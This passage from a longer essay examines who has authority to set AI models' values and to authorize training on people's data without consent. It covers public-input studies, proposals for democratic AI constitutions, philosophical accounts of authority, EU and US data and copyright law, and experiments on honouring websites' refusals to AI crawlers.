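One change OpenAI adopted concerned political persuasion, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics. The new wording allows political content for a broad audience on the same condition, and specifies that this applies to any topic, politician or party. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same change and two requests that OpenAI didn't grant. Many participants wanted the model to write more tailored political content,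 which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Many also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed to do more research and product work first.

OpenAI was probably right about targeted political messages. A single leaflet written for one undecided voter looks harmless, but ten million of them, each playing on a different reader's fears, could distort an election. The company says the study captured people's preferences about particular prompts and did not necessarily account for such social effects. The study therefore had the same weakness as consent forms. It collected individual answers about individual cases, and someone at OpenAI still had to judge their combined effect.

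### Criteria in the participants' own words

A ranking shows which answer someone preferred but not why. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (January 2026) released a dataset of the reasons behind the preferences in OpenAI's study. Participants had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset covered 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

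The full version keeps conflicting criteria. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny (a man having several wives) in rural Senegal. Some people wanted the model to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context. A shorter version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. For the Senegal prompt, it leaves out both criteria about religion. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants.

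To test the criteria, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. When one answer scored higher on the criteria than another, individual raters preferred it a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the group's combined ranking of each pair about 75% of the time. So the criteria predict the group's preferences better than any one person's, and a developer that relied on them would mostly be serving the average participant.

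The dataset lets outsiders see what the average leaves out. But unlike Polis users, participants couldn't vote on criteria that others wrote. If someone proposed a rule that nearly everyone would have supported, only that person's rating of it counted.

### Who writes the rules now

Neither company has handed the drafting to the public. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that anyone at the company can propose changes and that staff from many departments approve the final text. Dozens of employees have written parts of it. The company says it has made many changes in response to public feedback, including feedback forms, published criticism and its studies of public input, and that it is still investing in such studies. It also updates the text in response to problems found in testing, new safety policies and new products.

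Anthropic's current document is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which replaced the earlier list of principles in January 2026. It names Anthropic staff and "several Claude models" as authors and thanks external reviewers. On the document's web page, Anthropic calls it "the final authority on our vision for Claude". The company also says that some models built for specialised uses don't fully fit the constitution.

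The company still asks people what they want. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes a study of 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, many of whom wanted AI to give them more time for life outside work. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, the team responsible for the study uses its research to change Claude's behaviour. The study had far more participants than the 2023 experiment, but they answered questions about their hopes and fears rather than voting on principles. They were also all users, so the study left out people who are affected by Claude but have never used it.

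### Publishing the rules isn't the same as having authority

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri thinks this doesn't solve the central problem, which he calls a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to decide which principles AI models should follow. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri 2026) praises the seriousness of Anthropic's constitution but argues that publishing a document doesn't make its authors accountable to the people it governs. A team in San Francisco determined the values of Claude, which people all over the world use.

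Abiri finds it especially frustrating that Anthropic had already experimented with public input. The experiment showed that this was feasible and produced different principles, but the 2026 constitution doesn't mention the experiment and, in his view, incorporates none of its lessons. He describes the finding of 50% overlap as 50% divergence.

The two constitutions disagreed less than this suggests, because a principle that appears in only one needn't conflict with anything in the other. Anthropic would hardly have objected to making answers accessible to disabled people, for example. The experiment also had some effect, since Anthropic used one of its clauses in training a model that it released. But the 1,002 Americans who took part have no more authority over Claude's users in India than the team in San Francisco does.

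Abiri's argument about authority doesn't depend on how far the two constitutions diverge, though. If they had been identical, Anthropic would have had good evidence that Americans shared its values, but it could still have changed its constitution the next day without asking them.

Abiri also points out that a constitution protects people only where it applies. Anthropic told *Time* magazine that models for the US military wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution. In February 2026, the Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Those limits came from the company's contract. Abiri thinks such questions belong to legislatures, treaties and democratic publics, however principled the company's leaders are.

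His own proposal, Public Constitutional AI, would involve the public directly in drafting the constitutions that govern training. Public bodies might then interpret these constitutions through concrete cases, as courts do, and regulators might require developers to train the most advanced models accordingly. He presents this as one possible path and considers the form of such institutions unsettled.

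### Measuring how much power a process transfers

Companies can describe both a suggestion box and a binding vote as "public input". *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such cases by defining six levels of power that a company or government can transfer to a democratic process. It illustrates the levels with rules on how far an AI may try to persuade people.

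| Level | What the public process does | Rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules alone |
| L1 | Informs | The public makes recommendations, and the company decides what to do with them |
| L2 | Specifies | The public writes rules that take effect unless the company vetoes or amends them by a procedure fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Binds | The public writes rules that the company can't veto if they are feasible |
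| L4 | Starts automatically | A set condition triggers a binding process, whether or not the company wants one then |
| L5 | Governs itself | Public bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes |

Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI at about L1. The project could have reached L2 if Anthropic had stated in advance how it would edit the statements and on what grounds it could reject them, and L3 if the company had promised to adopt the result. OpenAI's 2025 study also seems to belong at L1, because OpenAI reviewed every proposal and could refuse any of them.

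Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding a company to the decision of a badly informed or unrepresentative group can be risky, so they assess how a process selects, informs and protects its participants as well as how much power it has. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, makes binding decisions about individual posts and reaches L4, but it isn't designed to represent users. Meta's public forums on AI are meant to be representative but reach only L1.

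They argue that a company has a stronger reason to give up power when a decision has large effects on third parties who can't reasonably avoid them. Collective effects fit this description. For example, an illustrator can close her account, but she can't opt out of competing with the model. By this reasoning, companies should give the public more than an advisory role in the decisions that individual consent handles worst.

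### A council with purchasing power behind it

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly chosen Americans, who would serve for two years after three months of briefings. The Council would select three constitutions, and the US government would buy only models that follow one of them. This would give the public more power without requiring developers to comply, though those that didn't would lose government contracts.

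The members would choose among draft constitutions submitted by AI companies, non-profits, university programmes and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would test how models behave under each draft and could reconvene the Council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate.

The government needs no special authorization to be choosy about what it buys, so the proposal avoids some of the difficulty that Abiri raises. But it matters a great deal who supplies the options, as Maya found when the company controlled the order of the votes. A large developer can afford to prepare a polished constitution and evidence that it works, whereas a group of novelists would first have to find 100,000 supporters. The Council could end up choosing among three companies' documents. The Council would also have no authority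 over people in other countries who use the same models.

### Writing down the losing side

Most of these methods produce a single text that does not show whose views were rejected. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the constitution record the disagreement. The proposal is for models that a state develops for its own population, with Denmark as the example. A public body would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves a question open, for instance because the answer depends on which country's law applies.

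A provision would count as contested only if informed people still disagreed about values after deliberating, and the disagreement followed a social division rather than a few individuals' tastes. The document would then include the minority's wording beside the main wording, with equal standing. The same people would draft both, so nobody could weaken the minority's version by writing it badly. If one group was repeatedly in the minority, anyone could see the pattern and ask whether others had captured the process.

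The model would still have to act. It could present both positions, refer the matter to a human, or follow the main wording unless a particular deployment called for the minority's. If most users never changed that default, equal standing would mean little in practice. The record would still be valuable to the losing side, as a dissenting opinion can be when a later court reconsiders a case.

Beltoft and colleagues also tested their process in a computer simulation. The process stayed stable when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as 75% of the deliberative body's members acted in good faith. This offers some reassurance about sabotage, but it depends on first finding a mostly trustworthy body, and it doesn't bear on whether that body has the right to decide.

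Whoever designs a public input process has to decide who takes part and how to settle disagreements before any participant can approve those choices. Every new constitution has this problem, including a country's. In a Danish programme, an elected parliament could authorize the designers and later replace them. When a company consults the public, the designers' authority comes only from the company's own decision to hold the consultation.

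### How a model behaves and whether to train it

All the company exercises concern how a model should behave, not whether the company may train it or on whose data. In Collective Constitutional AI, both models used the same pretraining data. The moderators removed the statement "The AI should be up to date with all current events" because changing the constitution couldn't bring that about. They would presumably also have removed a statement that the AI should not learn from novels without permission. OpenAI's participants had even less room to object, because their task was to rank and comment on answers to prompts that the company had picked.

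Even a perfect process for choosing a model's values would therefore not resolve the 200 refusers' complaint about their posts. If a representative assembly of the whole world wrote Claude's constitution and Anthropic had to obey it, a novelist could still object that the company trained on her book without permission, though she might like the way the model talks and even have voted for its rules. Huang and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They say they didn't address public input into organisational or governance decisions, and they worry about misrepresenting their method as suitable for those.

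Rules about a model's behaviour can still prevent some wrongs that involve data, such as revealing the illness the man's sister wrote about. But a rule against revealing it would protect him just as well if a single engineer had written it. A rule against copying living artists might help protect the illustrator's style, but it would not help her keep her clients.

A company could also ask the public the earlier questions. Ovadya and colleagues' levels apply to any decision, and one of their examples is whether to release a model. A developer could let a public body decide which kinds of data it may use, or whether it should train a more capable model at all. A company would find these decisions much harder to give up than the tone of its chatbot. The mandate of the company with 1,000 users is better judged by whether it has consulted anyone about them than by how many people helped write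 its constitution.

### What advisory input is worth

Defenders can accept all this and still think that partial input makes a model's values more legitimate. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles are easier for the public to understand and debate than the opaque choices of paid raters, which makes democratic deliberation more feasible. Ovadya and colleagues would rather judge companies by how much they improve on current practice than by an ideal. They think institutions need experience with small decisions before they can handle large ones. Beltoft and colleagues argue that an advisory process can still be legitimate, as long as its organizers are clear about how much power it gives people.

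A reasonable defence of consulting the public is that it gives people more reason to accept decisions they dislike. Suppose two developers adopt the same rule about discussing suicide. One consults a broad sample of people, including some who have been suicidal, publishes what they said and explains why it rejected some of their advice. The other consults nobody. A parent who dislikes the rule has more reason to accept the first developer's decision, because that developer took account of people like her and gave reasons she can challenge.

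But the parent's reason would disappear if the developer had asked only for show, which Frazier calls "participation washing". One way to tell is whether the public ever gets something the company didn't want. As far as is known, OpenAI responded to its study by clarifying a rule it already largely accepted, and it turned down or postponed the more controversial requests. Its reasons may have been good, but if a company follows the public's advice only when the company agrees with it, the public is providing information rather than authorization.

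Some critics would skip such exercises and let governments regulate. Ovadya and colleagues reply that developers know more about their models and can act faster, that models cross borders, and that some governments aren't very democratic. Frazier reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has raised the possibility of existing democratic institutions shaping AI constitutions but doubts that legislatures can currently handle such a technical task. These are good reasons for companies to consult the public while they wait for legislation, but they don't give a company the standing of a legislature. A legislature can also decide whose data developers may use, and it can enforce its decision without the company's permission.

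## The view that law can authorize training without consent

On this view, consent is the wrong test for AI training because a model's effects are a public matter, like the route of a road, and legislatures, courts and regulators exist to settle such matters. Governments do many things without the agreement of everyone affected. To build a road, a government needs a law that allows it, a fair procedure for hearing objections, and money to pay the people whose land it takes, but it doesn't need consent from each of them or from everyone who will live with the noise.

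### Hume's sleeping passenger

David Hume made the classic case against basing authority on consent in his essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748). Locke had argued that people who live in a country and use its roads tacitly consent to its government. Hume replied that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages has no real choice about leaving. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep. Staying aboard doesn't show that the man has agreed to obey the captain, because he would have to jump into the sea to leave. Similarly, someone who keeps using the internet after developers start scraping it hasn't thereby agreed to the scraping.

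Hume also thought consent would explain very little even if everyone had given it. Suppose all citizens had promised to obey the government. We could still ask why people have to keep their promises, and Hume's answer was that society couldn't function if they didn't. But society couldn't function without government either, so the same reason supports obedience directly, and the promise adds nothing.

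He thought property, too, rested on useful conventions. This view fits copyright, which legislatures created and have always limited. If an author's right to control copying comes from a statute, the statute could presumably also include an exception for training. The argument works less well for Ana's private letters, because a stranger who read them would seem to wrong her even in a country with no privacy law.

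### Raz on when to follow an authority

Even if society needs some government, we still have to know which decisions bind us. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed that an authority is legitimate over someone if she would better act on the reasons she already has by following its instructions than by relying on her own judgment.

When several factories discharge waste into one river, each owner has reason not to poison the people downstream, but none can tell how much is safe, because that depends on what the others discharge. A regulator can measure the river and set limits for everyone, and an owner who follows them will do less harm than one who guesses. A developer that wants to respect authors' refusals to have their work used in training has a similar problem, because authors express them in thousands of different ways. A law that set one standard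 signal for refusal would help the developer respect them, as it already ought to.

Under Raz's test, the same government can have authority over one person but not another. His example is an expert pharmacologist, who may have no reason to defer to the government about the safety of drugs. Similarly, a legislature might have authority over how authors signal a refusal but not over technical questions that developers understand better.

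Raz's test is harder to apply to people affected by training, because a law that permits training instructs them only to put up with it. It is unclear how putting up with it helps a novelist, for example, do anything she already has reason to do. The best answer is probably that she has reason to live on fair terms with people who disagree with her, and that a common rule makes this possible. But then it matters who makes the rule, and the legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz objects that Raz's test depends only on how good an authority's instructions are, so it leaves out what makes democratic procedures important.

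### Refusals that don't count

David Estlund gives democracy a larger role in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He imagines a flight attendant who, after a plane crash, tells a passenger to help her with the injured, and the passenger refuses. Estlund thinks the passenger is under her authority anyway, because it was wrong of him to refuse. Most people accept that consent given at gunpoint doesn't count, and Estlund argues that a refusal can also fail to count. He calls this idea normative consent.

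The view that law can authorize training without consent is easy to confuse with an appeal to hypothetical consent, which concerns what people would have agreed to if asked. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin explained why hypothetical consent doesn't bind anyone. Suppose that on Monday you would have sold a painting for $100 because you didn't know its value, and on Tuesday you learn that it is valuable. Nobody can make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that you would have accepted that price on Monday. A hypothetical contract, Dworkin wrote, is "no contract at all". Similarly, a novelist might well have licensed her books to a computer scientist for $50 if asked in 2015, but this doesn't entitle a developer to use them today.

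Hypothetical agreement can still serve as a test of fairness. If people would accept a rule without knowing whether they would be novelists, developers or patients, the rule probably doesn't sacrifice one group to another. But then the reason to follow the rule is its fairness, not anyone's agreement to it.

Normative consent isn't consent either, since the passenger said no. It depends on what he should have said, so it is of little use to a company that wants to ignore a refusal. A woman who won't let a developer train on posts about her illness usually does nothing wrong. Even a wrongful refusal can protect the person who refuses. A man who refuses out of spite to give his brother blood acts badly, but doctors still may not take it from him. Estlund's idea is about who has authority to give orders, not about what people may do to someone who refuses.

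He uses it to defend democratic law. Roughly, people would be wrong to reject a fair procedure that tends to make good decisions about urgent shared problems, so it binds them even if they reject it. For AI, this supports a parliament's authority to decide whether developers may train on the refusers' posts, but it doesn't give the company authority to decide that itself.

### Cement dust and illustrators

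Pollution law shows how public bodies can rule on an activity that affects many people without claiming that those people agreed to it. In 1970, New York's highest court decided a case about a cement plant near Albany whose dust and vibrations damaged neighbouring properties. The plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, while the permanent damage to the neighbours came to $185,000. The court let the plant keep running if it paid them that sum. One judge dissented because he thought the court was letting the company buy a licence to go on harming people.

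A legislature has more options than a court. It could allow training and tax the models to pay for retraining illustrators, allow training only for some purposes, or forbid it. It can also revise the law when the evidence about jobs improves, while a company with signed consent forms has no duty to reconsider. The people on the losing side won't have consented, since a vote isn't a form of group consent, but they will have had a say and can try to win next time.

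### Legitimate interest in the European Union

European privacy law already lets developers train on personal data without consent. The GDPR lists several legal grounds for using such data, and consent is only one of them. Solow-Niederman (2026), in *AI and Doctrinal Collapse*, notes that AI developers have generally relied on two others, the performance of a contract and "legitimate interests". A developer that relies on legitimate interests has to pass three tests:

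1. It is pursuing a real and lawful interest, such as building a useful product.
2. It needs the data for this, and no less intrusive method would work as well.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data don't outweigh its own.

People can then object. Ordinarily, they must give reasons relating to their own situation, and the company can continue if it has compelling grounds. Some developers let people opt out without giving reasons, partly because this helps the developers meet the third test.

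In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, issued an opinion on AI models. It accepted that legitimate interest can justify training but left regulators to judge each case. The Board said they should consider, for instance, whether people could reasonably have expected the use and what the developer did to protect them. It also said that a finished model can contain personal data. The opinion, as quoted by Solow-Niederman, treats a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, intentionally or not, is "insignificant".

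A German court soon applied these tests to Meta. The company had announced that from 27 May 2025 it would train on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU unless they objected. A consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop it, but the court refused on 23 May. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest, that no milder method would be as effective, and that users could protect themselves by objecting or by making their posts private.

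The court also considered sensitive information that users post about other people. It held that the GDPR's ban on using such data applies here only once the person concerned asks for its removal. So if the woman who wrote about her brother's illness had posted the story publicly on Facebook, Meta could have trained on it until he found out and complained. This puts a heavy burden on someone who may not know the post exists. The court ruled in emergency proceedings, after only a preliminary assessment, so another court could disagree after a full trial.

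The platform with 1,000 users could therefore skip its survey. It could announce its plan, wait a few weeks and train on the public posts of everyone who didn't object, including the 100 it can't reach. The GDPR covers only the living, so it doesn't protect any of the 100 who have died.

### The Digital Omnibus

EU lawmakers are now considering whether to write this practice into the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the rules on cookies, the Data Act and the AI Act (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The part that postpones AI Act deadlines has been in force since July 2026, but the part on personal data is still a proposal.

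The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. Their text would add an article to the GDPR allowing developers to use personal data to build and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The article would confirm a ground that developers often claim already but whose use has been legally disputed. People would keep their right to object (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but the member states declined and instead proposed new rules on replacing names with codes.

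Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against. The German objections that Rudl describes are mostly about cookies, so the three countries did not necessarily oppose the article on AI. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides then have to negotiate. Parliament's political camps were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

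In the headline of *AI* (2026), the privacy campaign group noyb calls the member states' decision "digital expropriation". Most people accept that a state may expropriate land for a road, so calling the law expropriation doesn't show that it would be illegitimate. But the comparison also counts against the law, because states normally take land for a public purpose and pay the owner, whereas a company that relies on legitimate interest can serve its own commercial purposes and owes people nothing for their data.

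### Copyright exceptions in the EU and Britain

Copyright is a separate question, because a novel may contain no personal data. The 2019 EU directive that allows extended collective licences also has two exceptions for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large amounts of material. Research organisations with lawful access to works may copy them to mine for scientific research, and authors can't opt out. Anyone else with lawful access may do so for any purpose, unless the copyright owner has expressly reserved the right. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable.

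The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations. The exception has limits even when an owner hasn't reserved anything. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised and could repeat. It held that the exception covers copying for analysis but not a model that stores the lyrics.

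Britain's exception is narrower, covering only non-commercial research. In December 2024, the government proposed extending it to commercial training, with an opt-out similar to the EU's. Musicians and writers campaigned against the plan, and only about 3% of respondents to the government's consultation supported it. Parliament passed a data law in 2025 without the extension, and in March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option. People who respond to consultations aren't a random sample, so the 3% is weak evidence of public opinion as a whole. But the episode shows how a legislature's procedures can give opponents a chance to stop a plan the government favours.

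### Fair use in the United States

American law has no specific exception for training. Developers rely on fair use, a general defence to copyright claims. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work.

Two federal judges in California applied these factors to books in June 2025. Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training was legal because it was fair use, in the case that later ended in a settlement. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but mainly because the authors suing Meta had made the wrong arguments and presented too little evidence. He thought that training without permission would be illegal in many cases. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that each decision covered a distinct use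 and was based on the evidence in that case.

The judges disagreed about whether a collective harm to authors should count. Chhabria thought a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if none of them copied anyone's text. Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well, since those children might also write competing books. Their disagreement resembles the one about whether the illustrator is in the baker's position. In the United States, whether this harm counts may depend on which judge hears the case.

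The first appeal court to consider AI training and fair use ruled for the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had built a legal search tool using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, sued. In February 2025, a judge found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes, as the ABA Journal reported. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the decision on 29 September 2026.

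Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners, states the conclusion in the title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court expressly said the case wasn't about generative AI, although lawyers expect other litigants to test its reasoning almost immediately. Ross also built its tool to compete with the service it had copied from, so its defense was weaker on that point than most chatbot developers' would be. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that, as of 5 November 2026, American courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work.

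### Public data and secret datasets

Solow-Niederman argues that developers benefit from having both copyright and privacy law apply to the same data. In the United States, the main purpose of copyright law is to give people an incentive to create, and that of privacy law is to give them control over information about themselves. But privacy law offers little protection once they have made that information public. A developer accused of scraping can therefore answer both copyright and privacy complaints by calling the data "public", then call it proprietary when someone asks to see the training data.

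Her main example is OpenAI, which has argued that training on publicly available material is fair use but resisted handing over one of its datasets in a lawsuit because the dataset was proprietary. When news publishers wanted it to keep and produce records of ChatGPT conversations, it objected that this would invade its users' privacy. Solow-Niederman thinks the privacy concerns are serious, but she criticizes companies for raising them only when convenient.

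She describes two tactics for getting data without much legal risk. In the first, which she calls "buy", a developer licenses data from another company. OpenAI and Google both made such deals with Reddit. A teenager newly diagnosed with an autoimmune disease might post in a Reddit support group for people with chronic illnesses. The teenager would have agreed to Reddit's terms but had no part in the deal, and probably would never have expected a developer to train on the post.

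In the second tactic, "ask", a company gets permission through its own terms of service or privacy policy. A 2025 study of six American chatbot developers found that all of them trained on users' chats by default. Asking works best for a company with billions of users, such as Meta, and much less well for a chip maker such as Nvidia, so it tends to help companies that are already powerful.

Both tactics fit poorly with the view that law can replace consent, because they still depend on a weak form of consent, a click on a long document. People who object have had little success in court. Solow-Niederman describes two early lawsuits that accused developers of violating privacy by scraping. Judges dismissed both complaints. The plaintiffs in one case then gave up, and those in the other dropped their privacy claims and kept a single copyright claim.

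She believes this threatens the rule of law, because people can't predict which rules will protect them and companies can choose the rules they prefer. But some of the switching is more defensible than she suggests. A web page can be public while the list of pages a developer selected is a trade secret. Her proposed remedy leaves room for such cases, because judges would presume that a party can't make incompatible claims at different points in a lawsuit, but the party could overcome the presumption with a good enough reason. A developer could then defend a secret list of public pages, but would have to explain why it cares about privacy only after it has finished scraping.

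### Whether any legislature has decided

The arguments from Raz and Estlund support decisions by bodies with the right kind of authority, so they justify training without consent only if such a body has decided to allow it. Congress wrote fair use into a statute in 1976, and the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and its copyright directive in 2019, all before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A town council that allowed market stalls in a square hasn't also approved a supermarket there. Similarly, it isn't obvious that lawmakers who had never seen a chatbot approved training one on everyone's writing.

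Defenders can reply that courts and regulators act under delegated authority. No legislature can foresee every technology, so legislatures write general standards and leave other bodies to apply them to new cases. Congress knowingly did this with fair use. The House report on the 1976 Copyright Act says that there was "no disposition to freeze the doctrine in the statute", especially at a time of rapid technological change. The GDPR likewise created the European Data Protection Board and tasked it with issuing opinions. A judge who applies fair use to Claude's training is doing a job Congress gave to judges, and Congress can pass a new law if it dislikes the result.

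Delegated authority is a good answer to anyone who says judges have no business deciding, but it covers only the questions a legislature has handed over. In a fair use case, the judge asks how the copying affects the market for the plaintiff's work. A privacy regulator asks about the people whose data the developer uses. Neither is responsible for deciding what should happen to a junior copywriter who has never published anything, or how a chatbot should talk to teenagers about suicide. A court that finds training was fair use has rejected one kind of complaint from one group of people, so the developer can't treat the ruling as public approval of the model.

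The objection is weaker in Europe, because lawmakers there have acted since ChatGPT appeared. The AI Act requires developers to respect copyright owners' opt-outs, which would make little sense unless lawmakers assumed that the exception could cover training. It also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including some that affect people who contributed no data. But these lawmakers represent only their own electorates, and the models are used in other countries too.

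The European Parliament will decide this question directly for personal data when it votes on the Digital Omnibus. If Parliament accepts the new article, it will be hard to say that nobody decided, though people could still think the decision was bad. If Parliament rejects it, developers could still rely on the old general clause, but they would be claiming delegated authority for something elected representatives had just refused to approve.

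Either way, lawmakers are deciding late. Developers have already trained the models and people rely on them, so a strict rule now would mean withdrawing products in daily use, whereas in 2019 it would only have meant not building them. Approving what has already happened is therefore easier for lawmakers than forbidding it. European lawmakers have tried to soften the result by letting people object, and the Cologne court relied on that right when it allowed Meta to go ahead. How much the right protects people depends on what happens to a model when someone objects.

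## Whether refusing changes the model or its effects

Consent gives people some control over AI training only if refusing makes a difference. One person's refusal barely changes the model. A novel of 100,000 words is one part in a hundred million of a training set of ten trillion words. If the novelist keeps her book out, nobody will notice a change in how well the model writes.

That may not have been her aim, though. She may have refused because she didn't want the developer to use her book, because she hoped to make the model worse at writing novels, or because she feared it would take her readers. Her refusal can achieve one of these aims without achieving the others.

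A company that says one novel adds nothing to its model can't also say it needs the novel, so it has little excuse for ignoring the novelist's refusal.

### Leaving out the websites that object

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance a model loses when its developer respects the refusals in websites' robots.txt files, in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* They started with a large collection of educational web pages and removed every page from sites that refused AI crawlers in January 2025, including pages that a crawler had copied years earlier, when the site still allowed it. This removed 8% of the text. They then trained two models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one from the full collection and one from the reduced one. Both had 1.5 billion weights, small by current standards.

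On ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model trained without the refused data averaged 42.8%, and the model trained with it averaged 42.5%. That lead comes entirely from one test, and on the other nine the model trained without the refused data averaged about 0.3 points lower. Both differences are negligible. Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers from the training data, as if the whole industry had refused, and the resulting model averaged 42.6%.

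Medicine was an exception. Fan and colleagues took models trained without the sites that had refused, then finished their training with or without the medical sites among them. After 1.7 trillion tokens in total, including those medical sites raised the score on one set of biomedical questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on another set about health and science from 44.5% to 46.9%. After 100 billion tokens, including them lowered the first score slightly and raised the second by 0.6 points. The differences are small, but they suggest that the gap could grow with longer training.

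General knowledge survived because other websites cover the same topics, sometimes in the same words. The share of pages that shared a long passage with a New York Times article fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, largely because other sites had republished the newspaper's work. So even when a developer honours a refusal, some of the refuser's text may reach the model through copies. Still, the model that respected refusals reproduced slightly less of a Times article when given its opening, and it answered slightly fewer questions about the articles correctly.

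Apertus, a family of models from Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, follows the same rule on a much larger scale. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The developers respected refusals retroactively, which removed about 8% of their English text and 4% of their text in other languages. On multilingual tests, the two models performed nearly as well as the best models whose developers publish all their data and code.

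A new version followed in October 2026. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the smaller model follows instructions better than any other model of its size that they tested. The larger one is well behind the best downloadable models. It scores 76.5% on a widely used exam of general knowledge, while Google's Gemma 4 scores 90.5% with fewer than half as many weights. This gap can't be attributed to the refusals, because the models differ in many other ways, and Xu and colleagues halved the larger model's planned training to save resources for their next project.

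Apertus isn't a test of consent, however, because its developers treat silence as permission. If they can't find a site's robots.txt file, they use the site. In one collection of images and text, excluding the sites known to object removed about 2% of the material, whereas keeping only sites in the team's robots.txt database would have removed about 96%. Even the sites kept under that stricter rule would only have failed to object, which doesn't show that they consented.

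### Training on openly licensed text

*The German Commons* (2025) points out that asking authors one by one is infeasible at the scale of the web. Some researchers instead use only text that is out of copyright or that its owners have licensed for any purpose. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues gathered eight terabytes of such text for *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, computer code and old books. They used it to train two models with 7 billion weights each, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion.

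On more than half the tests, the first model beat others of the same size and amount of training, although they were trained on unlicensed text. It was especially good at coding and worse at everyday common sense, perhaps because the collection contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport. The second was competitive with Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. Both scored below Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The Common Pile is too small to support that much training, and the two-trillion-token run already repeated some sources up to 16 times.

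An open licence is closer to consent than silence is, but it has the scope problem. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose one may not have had AI training in mind. A programmer who shared her code in 2012 was probably thinking of other programmers using it.

Developers can make up for a shortage of permitted text by having existing models write more. *MixtureVitae* (2025) presents a dataset that combines such synthetic text with permissively licensed material, and models trained on it outperform those trained on other permissively licensed datasets. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compared the MixtureVitae dataset with a leading web collection, using models with 1.7 billion weights. The average scores were close, mainly because MixtureVitae did much better on two tests that reward instruction-like text. On the other nine tests, the web collection led by 64% to 59%. Synthetic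 text also raises a doubt about consent, because if the model that wrote it was trained on novels without permission, the new model may benefit from those novels too.

The illustrator has more reason to care about image generators. CommonCanvas, an earlier project, trained one on openly licensed pictures and reported that people rated the results about as highly as those of Stable Diffusion 2, a popular generator at the time.

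### How many websites and people refuse

These experiments remove the sites that currently object, and the number of such sites has grown quickly. In 2024, the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces the origins of training data, audited the sites behind several major web collections. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that within a year, restrictions on AI crawlers went from covering almost none of the text to covering more than 5% of it, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

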